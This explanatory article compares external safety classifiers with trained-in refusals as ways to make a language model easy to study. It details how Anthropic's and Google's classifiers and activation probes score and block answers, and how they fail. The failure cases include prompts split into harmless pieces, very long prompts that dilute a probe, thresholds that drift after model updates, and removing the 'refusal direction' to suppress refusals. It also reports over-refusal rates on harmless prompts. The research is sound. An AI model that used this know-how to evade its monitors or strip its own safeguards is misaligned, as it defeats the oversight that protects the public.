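# External safety classifiers or trained-in refusals: what each does to our ability to study a language model

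## What are the two kinds of safeguard, and what makes a model easy to study?

A large language model is a program that continues text. How it continues depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network act on one another. Training adjusts those numbers. Companies that offer such models to the public as assistants want them to help with nearly everything except a few things, such as making weapons. There are two main ways to do this. Companies can add external classifiers, which are separate detectors that score prompts or answers and block the dangerous ones, or they can train the model to refuse, which changes its weights so that the model itself tends to decline.

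Most deployed systems use both external classifiers and trained-in refusals. The debate over how much to rely on each is usually about security and cost. But scientists also study language models to learn what they can do, how they do it and why they gave a particular response. One argument for classifiers is that they keep the safeguard outside the model being studied.

### From pretraining to a deployed assistant

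The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text and other data. They then pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has learned a good deal of chemistry, law and programming but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

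Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the responses they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. Instruction tuning uses these methods to make the model do what users ask, while refusal training uses them with examples in which the assistant responds to a harmful request by apologizing and declining. OpenAI's paper on safe completions describes standard refusal training as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model should comply fully if the prompt is safe and refuse if it is unsafe. OpenAI considers this approach brittle because it emphasizes when to refuse rather than what makes an output unsafe.

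In practice, instruction tuning and refusal training run together. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes deployed models as going through several rounds of fine-tuning that aim at helpfulness and harmlessness at once. So there may be no earlier copy of a given assistant that follows instructions well and has never learned to refuse. A developer who wants such a model, which researchers call a helpful-only variant, has to make it deliberately.

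In the last step before release, developers build a system around the model, and this is when they add external classifiers. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The report therefore divides safeguards into those "baked into the model parameters" during development and those that monitor and control the model in deployment. The guarded system is everything the user interacts with, including the classifiers. The bare model is the same weights run by a developer with the classifiers off.

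### One request through both designs

Suppose someone asks which household cleaners are unsafe to mix. The answer protects people who clean bathrooms, but it also tells a malicious person how to make a toxic gas. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on context, so a system that judges only content will refuse some honest users and help some dishonest ones wherever it draws the line.

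Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discusses almost this case in its published constitution for Claude. It treats the choice of response as a policy toward everyone who might send the same message, and imagines 1,000 different people sending this one. Most are curious or careful, the information is freely available, and the few with bad intentions gain little from a safety warning, so the model should name the chemicals to keep apart and explain why. A request for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home deserves more hesitation, though the chemistry is the same.

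Now put the question to a guarded system built on a helpful-only model. A classifier may score the prompt first and let it through. The model writes its answer. A classifier then scores that answer, in some designs together with the prompt, and the system compares the score with a threshold that the developer has set. Below the threshold, the user reads the answer. Above it, the user gets a block message, or the system passes the question to a less capable model. The decision happens at that comparison, outside the model. The model wrote the same answer whether or not anyone got to read it, and the developer can file the answer next to the score. (If the classifier stops the prompt at the door, of course, there is no answer to file.)

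A refusal-trained model makes no such comparison, and nobody has specified a threshold for it. Somewhere in the network's layers, the activity produced by the question shifts toward helping or declining, and the outcome tends to show in the first few words of the response. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, reports work by Qi and colleagues that found safety behaviour disproportionately concentrated in the earliest part of the output. The weights that store the chemistry and the weights that produce the refusal belong to the same network.

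Whether a trained model refuses also depends partly on chance, because models draw their words at random from a probability distribution. William_S (2023), in *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, pointed out that a model with a 99% probability of refusing will still sometimes comply. But a trained model can give the warning about cleaners and leave out the recipe, which a gate cannot do.

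The two designs are short to write in symbols. Let f(x; θ) be the answer that a model with weights θ gives to a prompt x. Let c(x, y; φ) be a classifier, with weights φ of its own, that scores how harmful an answer y looks as a reply to x. With a threshold t and a block message b, the guarded system G returns

G(x) = f(x; θ) if c(x, f(x; θ); φ) < t, and G(x) = b otherwise.

Refusal training produces a different function,

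R(x) = f(x; θ + Δ),

where Δ is whatever the training did to the weights. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, set the schemes side by side in nearly this form. The contrast they draw from it is that a separate classifier isolates safety in φ, where developers can work on it alone, while training leaves safe behaviour and ordinary behaviour entangled in a single set of parameters.

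Any two models of the same shape differ by some Δ, so the formula doesn't specify whether the change is large or small, or whether it is confined to one part of the network or spread throughout it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) investigates this by comparing a safety-trained model with its unaligned counterpart to find which parameters carry the refusal. The clean contrast between G and R is also rare in practice, because a typical deployed system puts f(x; θ + Δ) inside the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents its classifiers as a way to catch attacks that might otherwise get past Claude's built-in safety training. If those classifiers were switched off, the model would still have its Δ.

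### Three parts of legibility

A model is easy to study, or legible, to the extent that researchers can tell what it does and why. Legibility has three parts, behaviour, mechanism and attribution, and a safeguard can help with one while it hurts another.

A tester studies a model's behaviour by sending prompts and reading the answers. If the tester wants to know whether a model could guide a novice through a dangerous synthesis, a refusal is nearly worthless as evidence, because a model that lacks the knowledge and a model that withholds it can give the same refusal. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* gives this as a main reason helpful-only models exist, because ordinary assistants often refuse the questions that tests of dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity have to include. A classifier that blocks the answer hides just as much from a tester who has only the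 guarded system, but the classifier's owner can turn it off.

A model's mechanism is what researchers can read from its weights and its activations, the numbers that pass between layers as the model processes a prompt. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) criticise current methods for encoding safe behaviour implicitly in the parameters, so that "we cannot easily inspect why a model refuses a request". This may overstate the difficulty. Arditi and colleagues compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models, and found in each model a single direction of activity that controls refusal.

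Attribution is knowing which component of a system caused a given response. If the question about cleaners gets a block message, a classifier may have misfired or the model may have declined. The developer of a guarded system can check the classifier's score, but a user often can't tell which happened, and neither can an outside researcher who sees only what the user sees.

Attribution does not always favour classifiers. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) trains a model to commit to a safety plan before it answers, and argues that the plan gives auditors measurements they can't get from a system with only an external guard, because the guard makes its decision outside the model. A classifier's log shows that the score was too high, but not how the model would have judged the request if it had made the decision itself.

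### The argument, and what could overturn it

No one appears to have published a paper that states and tests the full argument that legibility favors external classifiers, so it has to be pieced together from work with different aims. William_S proposed that a model should emit a hidden marker before every refusal. Developers could then measure the probability of refusal directly, and testers could suppress the marker to see what the model is capable of. Feng and colleagues insert an explicit safety bit between the network's layers, which researchers can read and set by hand. Krishna and colleagues attach small adapters that reuse the model's internal activity and leave its parameters unchanged. All of them see a problem with safety that is spread through the weights, but none concludes that developers should simply rely on standard external classifiers.

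Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. External classifiers do not change the model's weights.
2. Refusal training does change them, and the change reaches the computations that researchers want to study.
3. A model without that change shows its capabilities and computations more directly.
4. So a developer who cares about the science of the model should put the protection against misuse in classifiers, as far as security allows.

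Premise 1 is close to true by construction when the classifier is a separate program. It still holds for the first stage of Anthropic's newer system, which reads Claude's activations, because reading them does not alter the weights. Evidence that the safeguard affects how the model is trained would overturn the premise. Anthropic's possible next steps include training models to resist obfuscated outputs, which would make classification easier, but a model trained with its classifier in mind would differ from one trained without a classifier.

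Premise 2 combines the trivial claim that training changes a model's weights with the contested claim that this change matters to a researcher. Whether it matters depends on how far the change spreads, which studies of model internals have begun to examine. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method, as well as the data, reshapes how a model computes a refusal. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked refusal circuits, the small subnetworks that produce refusals, across training checkpoints and found that they changed progressively. The paper suggests that these updates may disturb parameters that ordinary tasks also use.

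Other results suggest that refusal is thin. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports the view that safety fine-tuning often works as a suppressive "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in place. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) took directions that steer refusal from fine-tuned checkpoints in four model families and found that they kept their function after all but one of the further training methods it tried. Those models were already fine-tuned, so the result bears only indirectly on the first step away from θ. Security researchers report thin, separable refusal as a weakness because an attacker can strip it off, but the same property helps legibility because a scientist can set it aside too. If refusal is separable in this way, premise 2 loses most of its force. *EvalSafetyGap* treats how deeply safety is integrated as an open measurement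 question, which seems right.

Premise 3 is probably the weakest. It assumes that removing refusal training uncovers something more original underneath. Studies of helpful-only models and base models can test that, and some of their findings cast doubt on it. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined existing helpful-only models and found that some had become misaligned in broader ways, others still refused, and most were sycophantic, hard to steer and incoherent in character. It also reports that better training can mitigate these faults, so they don't settle whether the premise is true. They do show that a helpful-only model is shaped by its own training choices and is not simply the assistant without refusal training.

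The post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models also refuse requests, and the discussion beneath it attributes part of this to ChatGPT output that leaked into later training data. If a model has some disposition to refuse before any refusal training, then θ in the formulas already includes some refusal, and Δ does not account for all of it.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone, because a researcher benefits from an unmodified model only if she can run it without the classifiers. The developer's staff can usually arrange that. Someone outside the company who sends the question about cleaners through the public interface gets whatever the guarded system returns, so she doesn't benefit from the unmodified weights behind it.

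## How do external classifiers work, and how separate from the model are they?

One premise of the argument for classifiers is that they don't change the guarded model's weights. That is true of every classifier Anthropic has described in detail, but external classifiers differ in how much they depend on the model. Some read only text and could guard almost any model. Others read one model's activations and can fail when the developer updates that model.

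### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic's first version starts with a list of rules in plain English. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this list a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*, but it is a different document from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. In their published example, which concerns chemical weapons, one part restricts help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. Another part lists what the classifier should let through, from school chemistry to making a sandwich. This part also includes crimes that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as phishing and insider trading, because the classifier's only job is to catch requests for help with chemical weapons. Something else, usually the model's trained-in refusals, has to deal with a request for a phishing email.

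The rules are too short to train on, so the developers turn them into examples. A helpful-only model writes prompts that span the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them, because an ordinary assistant would refuse much of this work. Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse, so another language model filters out the refusals. The developers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The helpful-only model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors, rather than users, supply additional harmless conversations. A developer who builds classifiers this way therefore needs a helpful-only model, which capability testers also want.

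The classifiers are language models that the developers fine-tune on these examples. An input classifier scores the prompt, and an output classifier scores the answer. The output classifier has to work while the guarded model is still writing, because a chat interface shows each token (a word or piece of a word) as it arrives. A classifier that waited for the whole answer would either delay it or let the user read any harmful part first.

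So the output classifier produces a score at every token. The score estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out to be harmful, given the tokens so far. In training, the classifier minimises

L = λ · L_text + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t),

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, p_t is the score at token t, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets how much it counts. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling.

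Once the system stops an answer, it can't undo the decision, so in use only the highest score so far matters. But if training uses only the highest score, only one token in each answer produces a learning signal, and training becomes unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore define p_t as each token's own score at the start of training and gradually shift it to the running maximum.

If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the stream, but this can happen after harmful information has already appeared. Sharma and colleagues checked how often this happened in 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. They took the answers that the output classifier had blocked and the input classifier had missed, and cut each one where the stream would have stopped. A language model judged that 117 of these fragments contained harmful information.

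The threshold is a policy decision that the developer can change immediately, without any training. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. One limit was that the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An early prototype, which they tuned for robustness, blocked about 44% of traffic.

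### Reading the prompt and answer together

The first design scored prompts and answers separately, which left it open to attack. An attacker could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces, or have the model reply in a disguised form that made sense only next to the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone first, then scores the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes. The existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so this took no special training. Attackers whom Anthropic paid to test the system found serious vulnerabilities less often, though the new classifier needed more compute.

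Scoring the prompt and answer together, rather than with separate classifiers, makes it slightly harder for a developer to tell which one caused a block. The developer can still check whether the exchange score was already high before the model began to answer, but if it rose partway through the answer, the log does not show how much the prompt contributed.

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put the classifiers in a cascade. A classifier that uses little compute scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. A flag at the first stage leads to another check rather than a refusal, so the developer can set the first threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. In the first version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

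Other companies use cascades too. OpenAI's begins with a classifier that only determines whether the conversation is about biology, as Cunningham and colleagues note. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version with two thresholds on prompts about cyberattacks. A detector that needs little compute scores each prompt first. The system lets the prompt through if the score is low, flags it if the score is high, and consults a language model only when the score falls in between. Unlike Anthropic's, this first detector can flag a prompt without a second check. In both systems the first detector can clear a prompt without one, so the stronger classifier never sees the harmful prompts that the first one misses.

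### Probing the model's own activations

In the production version of Anthropic's system, the first stage is not a language model. As the guarded model reads a prompt and writes an answer, each layer produces activations, which Anthropic describes as normally "used, then discarded". A linear probe takes a weighted sum of them before they disappear. At token t it computes

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b).

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all the layers, W is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sum inside the brackets is called a logit, which I write as z_t below.

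The function σ converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1, so a positive logit means that the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one then turns to weapons, an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph. Two changes to the training deal with this problem and with stray false alarms.

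The first is smoothing. Instead of using each token's logit by itself, training uses the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

Averaging the probe's logits over a window of tokens prevents one odd token from getting an exchange flagged. If one token has a logit of 10 and the fifteen before it have logits of −2, the average is −1.25, and the probe still classifies the text as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues tested other window lengths and found that detection got worse with much shorter or much longer ones. In deployment they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

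Google's results show why the window can't cover the whole prompt. Kramár and colleagues placed attacks in very long prompts, and a linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them because the harmful part was a tiny share of the text. A more elaborate probe that scored ten-token windows and kept the highest score missed 3%. One variant that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens had the opposite problem and flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

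The second change is to the loss, which gives each position a weight:

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ).

The weights add up to 1 and rise steeply with the logit. The constant τ sets how steeply, and Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has three positions, with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3. The third gets about 99.8% of the weight, so the loss is only about 0.06, even though the probe rated the first two positions as harmless. With equal weights the loss would be about 2.7, nearly all of it from those two positions. If a harmless exchange had the same logits, the third position would still get nearly all the weight, but its high logit would be wrong and the loss would be about 3. This large loss is intentional, because in a live system one confident false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

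If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

The system combines the two detectors because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested a range of weights on a similar pair of detectors and found that an equal split was close to the best, but they give no other reason for weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Neither detector's result automatically overrides the other's at this stage. If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the final logit is 0.65, which still leans towards harmful.

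### How much of the model each design uses

The most separate design is a classifier that has its own weights and reads only text. It leaves the guarded model unchanged, and Sharma and colleagues point out that it requires no change to how the developer fine-tunes that model. It also doesn't need retraining just because the model has changed. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that such detectors are easier to reuse across models, since all the models produce text. A new model might still write in ways the classifier's training data didn't cover, so a careful developer would test the classifier again.

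A classifier with separate weights may still not be independent of the model it guards. Anthropic's early prototype classifier was a fine-tuned copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the model failed to detect a disguised request, its copy could plausibly miss it too.

A probe also leaves the model's weights alone, but it depends on the model far more than a text classifier does, because it is fitted to one particular set of activations. Duan trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and changed the models in twelve ways. He measured the damage with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

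Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. Full retraining was often unnecessary. In one set of tests, a correction that needed only unlabelled activations from the old and new models fixed all 111 cases that needed repair.

A probe's threshold can also become wrong while the probe still ranks prompts correctly. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUC would have missed the problem. A simple fix is to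 run stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. The stored prompts must be protected, because an attacker who adds harmful ones can raise the threshold.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a model themselves and found that safety training changed the detector's false-alarm rate more than the same amount of general training did. For developers who use both kinds of safeguard, this means that another round of refusal training can change how often the detector raises false alarms, even though the detector is outside the model's weights.

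Some probes follow the prompt with a question about whether the content is harmful, and read the model's activations at that question. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that adding such a question consistently improves detection. The weights stay the same, but the model has to process extra text that only the detector needs.

The least separate design shares most of the model's computation and retrains a copy of the rest. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues let the guarded model process a prompt as usual up to its final layer. The original final layer then produces the answer, while a retrained copy completes a question about the prompt with "harmful" or "not". This detector performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs a quarter of the guarded model's computation. Retraining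 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement, which suggests that most of what the detector needs is already present near the end of the network. The study covered only prompts, and nobody had yet attacked these detectors directly.

The re-use study gives three reasons not to train the main model to do the classifying: side effects on the model's performance, less freedom to patch the safeguard later, and more complexity in an already complicated training process. These are engineering concerns, but the worry about side effects is close to the one behind the legibility argument. The study did not test what happens to the branch when the main model changes. Since the copied layer depends on activations from particular earlier layers, it should become less accurate as those layers change, much as a probe does, and it has many more weights to retrain.

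In all three designs, the detector stays separate from the model only as long as developers do not train the model against it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers repeatedly refitted probes during such training, and the probes ended up as much as 90 degrees from their original directions.

### What the probe adds to the classifier

The case for combining a probe with a text classifier rests on a comparison by Cunningham and colleagues of how several detectors ranked the same jailbreak attempts by score. The rankings from the probe and a small external classifier agreed less than those from two external classifiers, and combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks. Agreement was lower even though the probe was trained on labels from another Constitutional Classifier, which might have made its scoring resemble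 that classifier's.

One plausible explanation is that the guarded model's activations contain information about harm that a smaller model does not extract from the text. The guarded model has to work out what a disguised request means in order to answer it, and that meaning should be represented somewhere in its activations. Anthropic compares the probe's reading to Claude's "gut intuitions", but a difference in rankings is too little evidence for that comparison.

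The probe's disagreement with the two external classifiers could have more ordinary explanations. Both classifiers are fine-tuned language models, so it isn't surprising that they resemble each other. The probe has a different form and loss function, and it reads the activations of a model that is presumably larger than either classifier. A better test would compare the probe with a text classifier the same size as the guarded model. If the two still disagreed as much, that would strengthen the case that there is something special in the guarded model's activations.

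It is also unclear whether Anthropic's probes detect what the model learned about harm in pretraining or something that refusal training added, because the assistants they run on have already had safety training. Similarly, the suffix in *Prompted to Discriminate* helped even when it named no criterion for classifying the prompt, and the paper leaves open whether the suffix makes prompts easier to read in general or draws on the model's existing safety training. If probes depend on refusal training, replacing that training with probes would make the probes themselves less effective. Researchers could check by fitting the same probe to a helpful-only variant of the model.

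### Is the classifier any easier to understand?

The classifier is also a neural network, and nobody can fully explain how it arrives at a score. A sceptic could say that if we don't understand why a model refuses, it is hard to see what we gain by having another model refuse instead.

Sharma and colleagues say that people can understand a classifier's intended behaviour by reading the rules in its constitution. To turn those rules into a classifier, developers have a model write examples, filter and transform them, and train the classifier on the results. Any of these steps could introduce a pattern that nobody meant to teach. A researcher can use the rules to identify a mistake, but not to explain why the classifier's weights produced it.

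Linear probes are simpler, but they can still be hard to interpret. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, based on an open model, a probe reads 4,096 activations at each of 46 layers, so it has 188,416 weights. A researcher can calculate exactly how much each activation added to a score without knowing what any of them represents. Google's better probes pass the activations through small neural networks first, so even that calculation is harder to interpret. Kramár and colleagues also trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and found that results could vary substantially. Two probes with the same design and training data may therefore have learned somewhat different things.

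A developer can still inspect much of the system. The rules are written in English, and the scores show where in an answer the system began to detect a problem. If the developer logs the probe's and classifier's logits separately, the logs also show which detector was responsible for a decision. The developer can replay old traffic with a different threshold and count how many decisions would change.

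In Anthropic's first bug bounty, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues investigated and found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful content correctly, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through afterwards. Because the classifier and the software around it were separate parts, the researchers could tell which one had failed.

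Much of the rest is secret. Sharma and colleagues leave out some details of their method for security reasons, and the re-use study omits details of the models' architecture for commercial reasons. Cunningham and colleagues publish the weights used in the final score but not the production thresholds. Anthropic's staff can look up a threshold or search the training data, but even they can't simply read off what the classifier's weights have learned.

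How much the sceptic's point matters depends on what a researcher wants to study. Someone studying how the guarded model reasons about chemistry can switch the classifier off, so its opacity doesn't matter. It does matter to a researcher asking why the system blocked a harmless question about household cleaners, because they can find out which detector fired and at which word, but not what in the text made the score so high.

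## What does refusal training change inside a model?

The argument for classifiers depends on the assumption that refusal training affects the computations researchers want to study. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a network computes its outputs, have tested parts of that assumption, almost entirely on fairly small open models.

### Three ways to train a refusal

The simplest method is imitation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, write the goal as choosing weights θ that minimise the average of

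ℓ(f_θ(x), y⁺),

where x is a prompt, y⁺ is the response the developers prefer, and the loss ℓ falls as the model gives that response a higher probability. The harmless examples matter, because a model that saw only refusals could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

Imitation never shows the model what to avoid. Preference optimisation does, by adding a rejected response y⁻ to each prompt. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and measure progress against it. Let g⁺ be how far the loss on the preferred response has fallen since then, and g⁻ how far the loss on the rejected response has fallen. Training maximises the average of

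log σ(β · g⁺ − γ · g⁻),

where σ is the same function that turned a probe's logit into a probability, and β and γ set how much each term counts. Suppose both are 1, and training has cut the loss on a refusal from 3 to 1 while raising the loss on a harmful answer from 1 to 2. Then g⁺ is 2, g⁻ is −1, and σ(3) is about 0.95, up from 0.5 at the start. Pushing the two responses further apart now gains little, so training moves on to prompts where the model still has the order wrong. A later variant called ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) does without the frozen copy and directly raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

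A third method trains the model to write out its reasons before it decides whether to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama models this way. When asked where to buy a can of Coke, a Gemma model first noted that the question concerned a commonly used product and was therefore safe. A Llama model misjudged a harder prompt, which asked for social media posts hinting that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. It reasoned that this was creative writing, called it safe and wrote the posts. A researcher can at least read where that judgement seems to have gone wrong, which a refusal or an answer alone would not show.

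All of these methods teach a choice between answering and declining, unlike the newer safe-completion training, which judges the content of the answer.

### The refusal direction

Much of the research on what such training leaves in the network starts from the direction that Arditi and colleagues reported in June 2024. A direction here is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the model's activations, and it works like a compass bearing in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find it, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. They recorded the activations just after the instruction ended, where the model is about to start its reply, and took the difference of the two averages:

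r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

The subtraction mostly cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as being short English instructions. Each layer and position gives its own candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that most strongly controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while disturbing the model's other behaviour least.

A difference between averages is only a correlation, so the researchers ran two causal tests. They first suppressed the direction while each model responded to 100 harmful instructions, and refusal rates dropped. They then added the direction while each model responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, a Gemma model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The results held in all 13 chat models tested, which came from five families and ranged from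 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through preference optimisation and others through plain fine-tuning, so the direction doesn't seem to be a by-product of one training method.

The tests also roughly show how separable refusal is. With the direction removed, the largest model in each family scored within 1.4 percentage points of its original result on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge. But scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics chat models refuse. So removing the direction also affects some answers that are not refusals.

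"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes its work as an existence proof and leaves open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

### Recognising harm and acting on it

Given plain requests in English, a chat model refuses nearly all harmful ones and answers nearly all harmless ones. A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts could therefore track either whether the model classifies a request as harmful or whether it will refuse. To tell these apart, a researcher needs harmful prompts that the model answers.

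*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten languages that are common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six that are rare there, such as Yoruba and Khmer. They still answered about 90% of harmless prompts in those six languages, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to respond sensibly.

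Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models fail to detect harm in Yoruba. They took a direction from activations in the common languages, using the same difference of averages, and measured how well it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the other languages. The AUC, the ranking measure that Duan used for probes, was above 0.85 for most languages, often including those where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts. The activations therefore contained information about harm, but scores in rare languages were lower overall, and harmful prompts less often reached the range where refusals happen. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals, though the models still answered some prompts.

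This suggests that at least part of what the 2024 method detects is recognition of harm, and that refusal is a further step that can fail separately. It doesn't show that the model uses this information the way the researchers did in their measurement. The refusal counts also come from another language model, which agreed with human judges 92.5% of the time and tended to count too many refusals.

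Models that reason in writing before they answer add another complication. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. Changing its activations affected its decisions much less than in ordinary chat models, as long as the original written reasoning stayed in place. Different reasoning text could also change the decision without any direct intervention on the activations. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends jointly on the activations and the written reasoning. They tested only one model and did not establish whether the reasons it wrote were the reasons it acted on. Still, many current assistants reason before they answer, and a researcher who looked only for a direction in their activations could miss part of the mechanism.

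Even in ordinary chat models, a single direction may not fully describe refusal. Nguyen and colleagues cite Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who describe refusal as a cone containing several independent directions, with the difference of averages as its axis. If they are right, the single direction is a useful approximation, and its accuracy could vary with how the developer trained the model.

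### Three training methods compared

Nguyen and colleagues tested that dependence on training in September 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: by imitation, by imitation with written reasoning, and by ORPO. The two imitation methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, which the researchers built by matching the safety prompts to the larger collection they came from.

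The models differed in more than their training objective, although the paper presents that as the only variable. ORPO used different data, and the models trained on written reasoning saw text from GPT-4o that the plain imitation models never did. The paper describes all three starting models as base models, but it also calls Qwen3-8B a reasoning model with a thinking mode that can be switched on or off, which suggests that it had already had some post-training.

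The behavioural results show how much the methods differ. The harmful prompts included 2,000 disguised ones from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, some plain and some wrapped in known jailbreaks. XSTest supplied 250 harmless prompts that look suspicious. The first two columns give the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, and the last gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

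| Model | Training | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | StrongREJECT, harmful answers | XSTest, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None added | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
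| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

All three models gave the fewest harmful answers on both tests when trained with ORPO, although an appendix to the paper attributes the strongest reduction to training with reasoning. Training with reasoning caused the fewest false refusals on Gemma and Qwen, while plain imitation caused the most on all three models.

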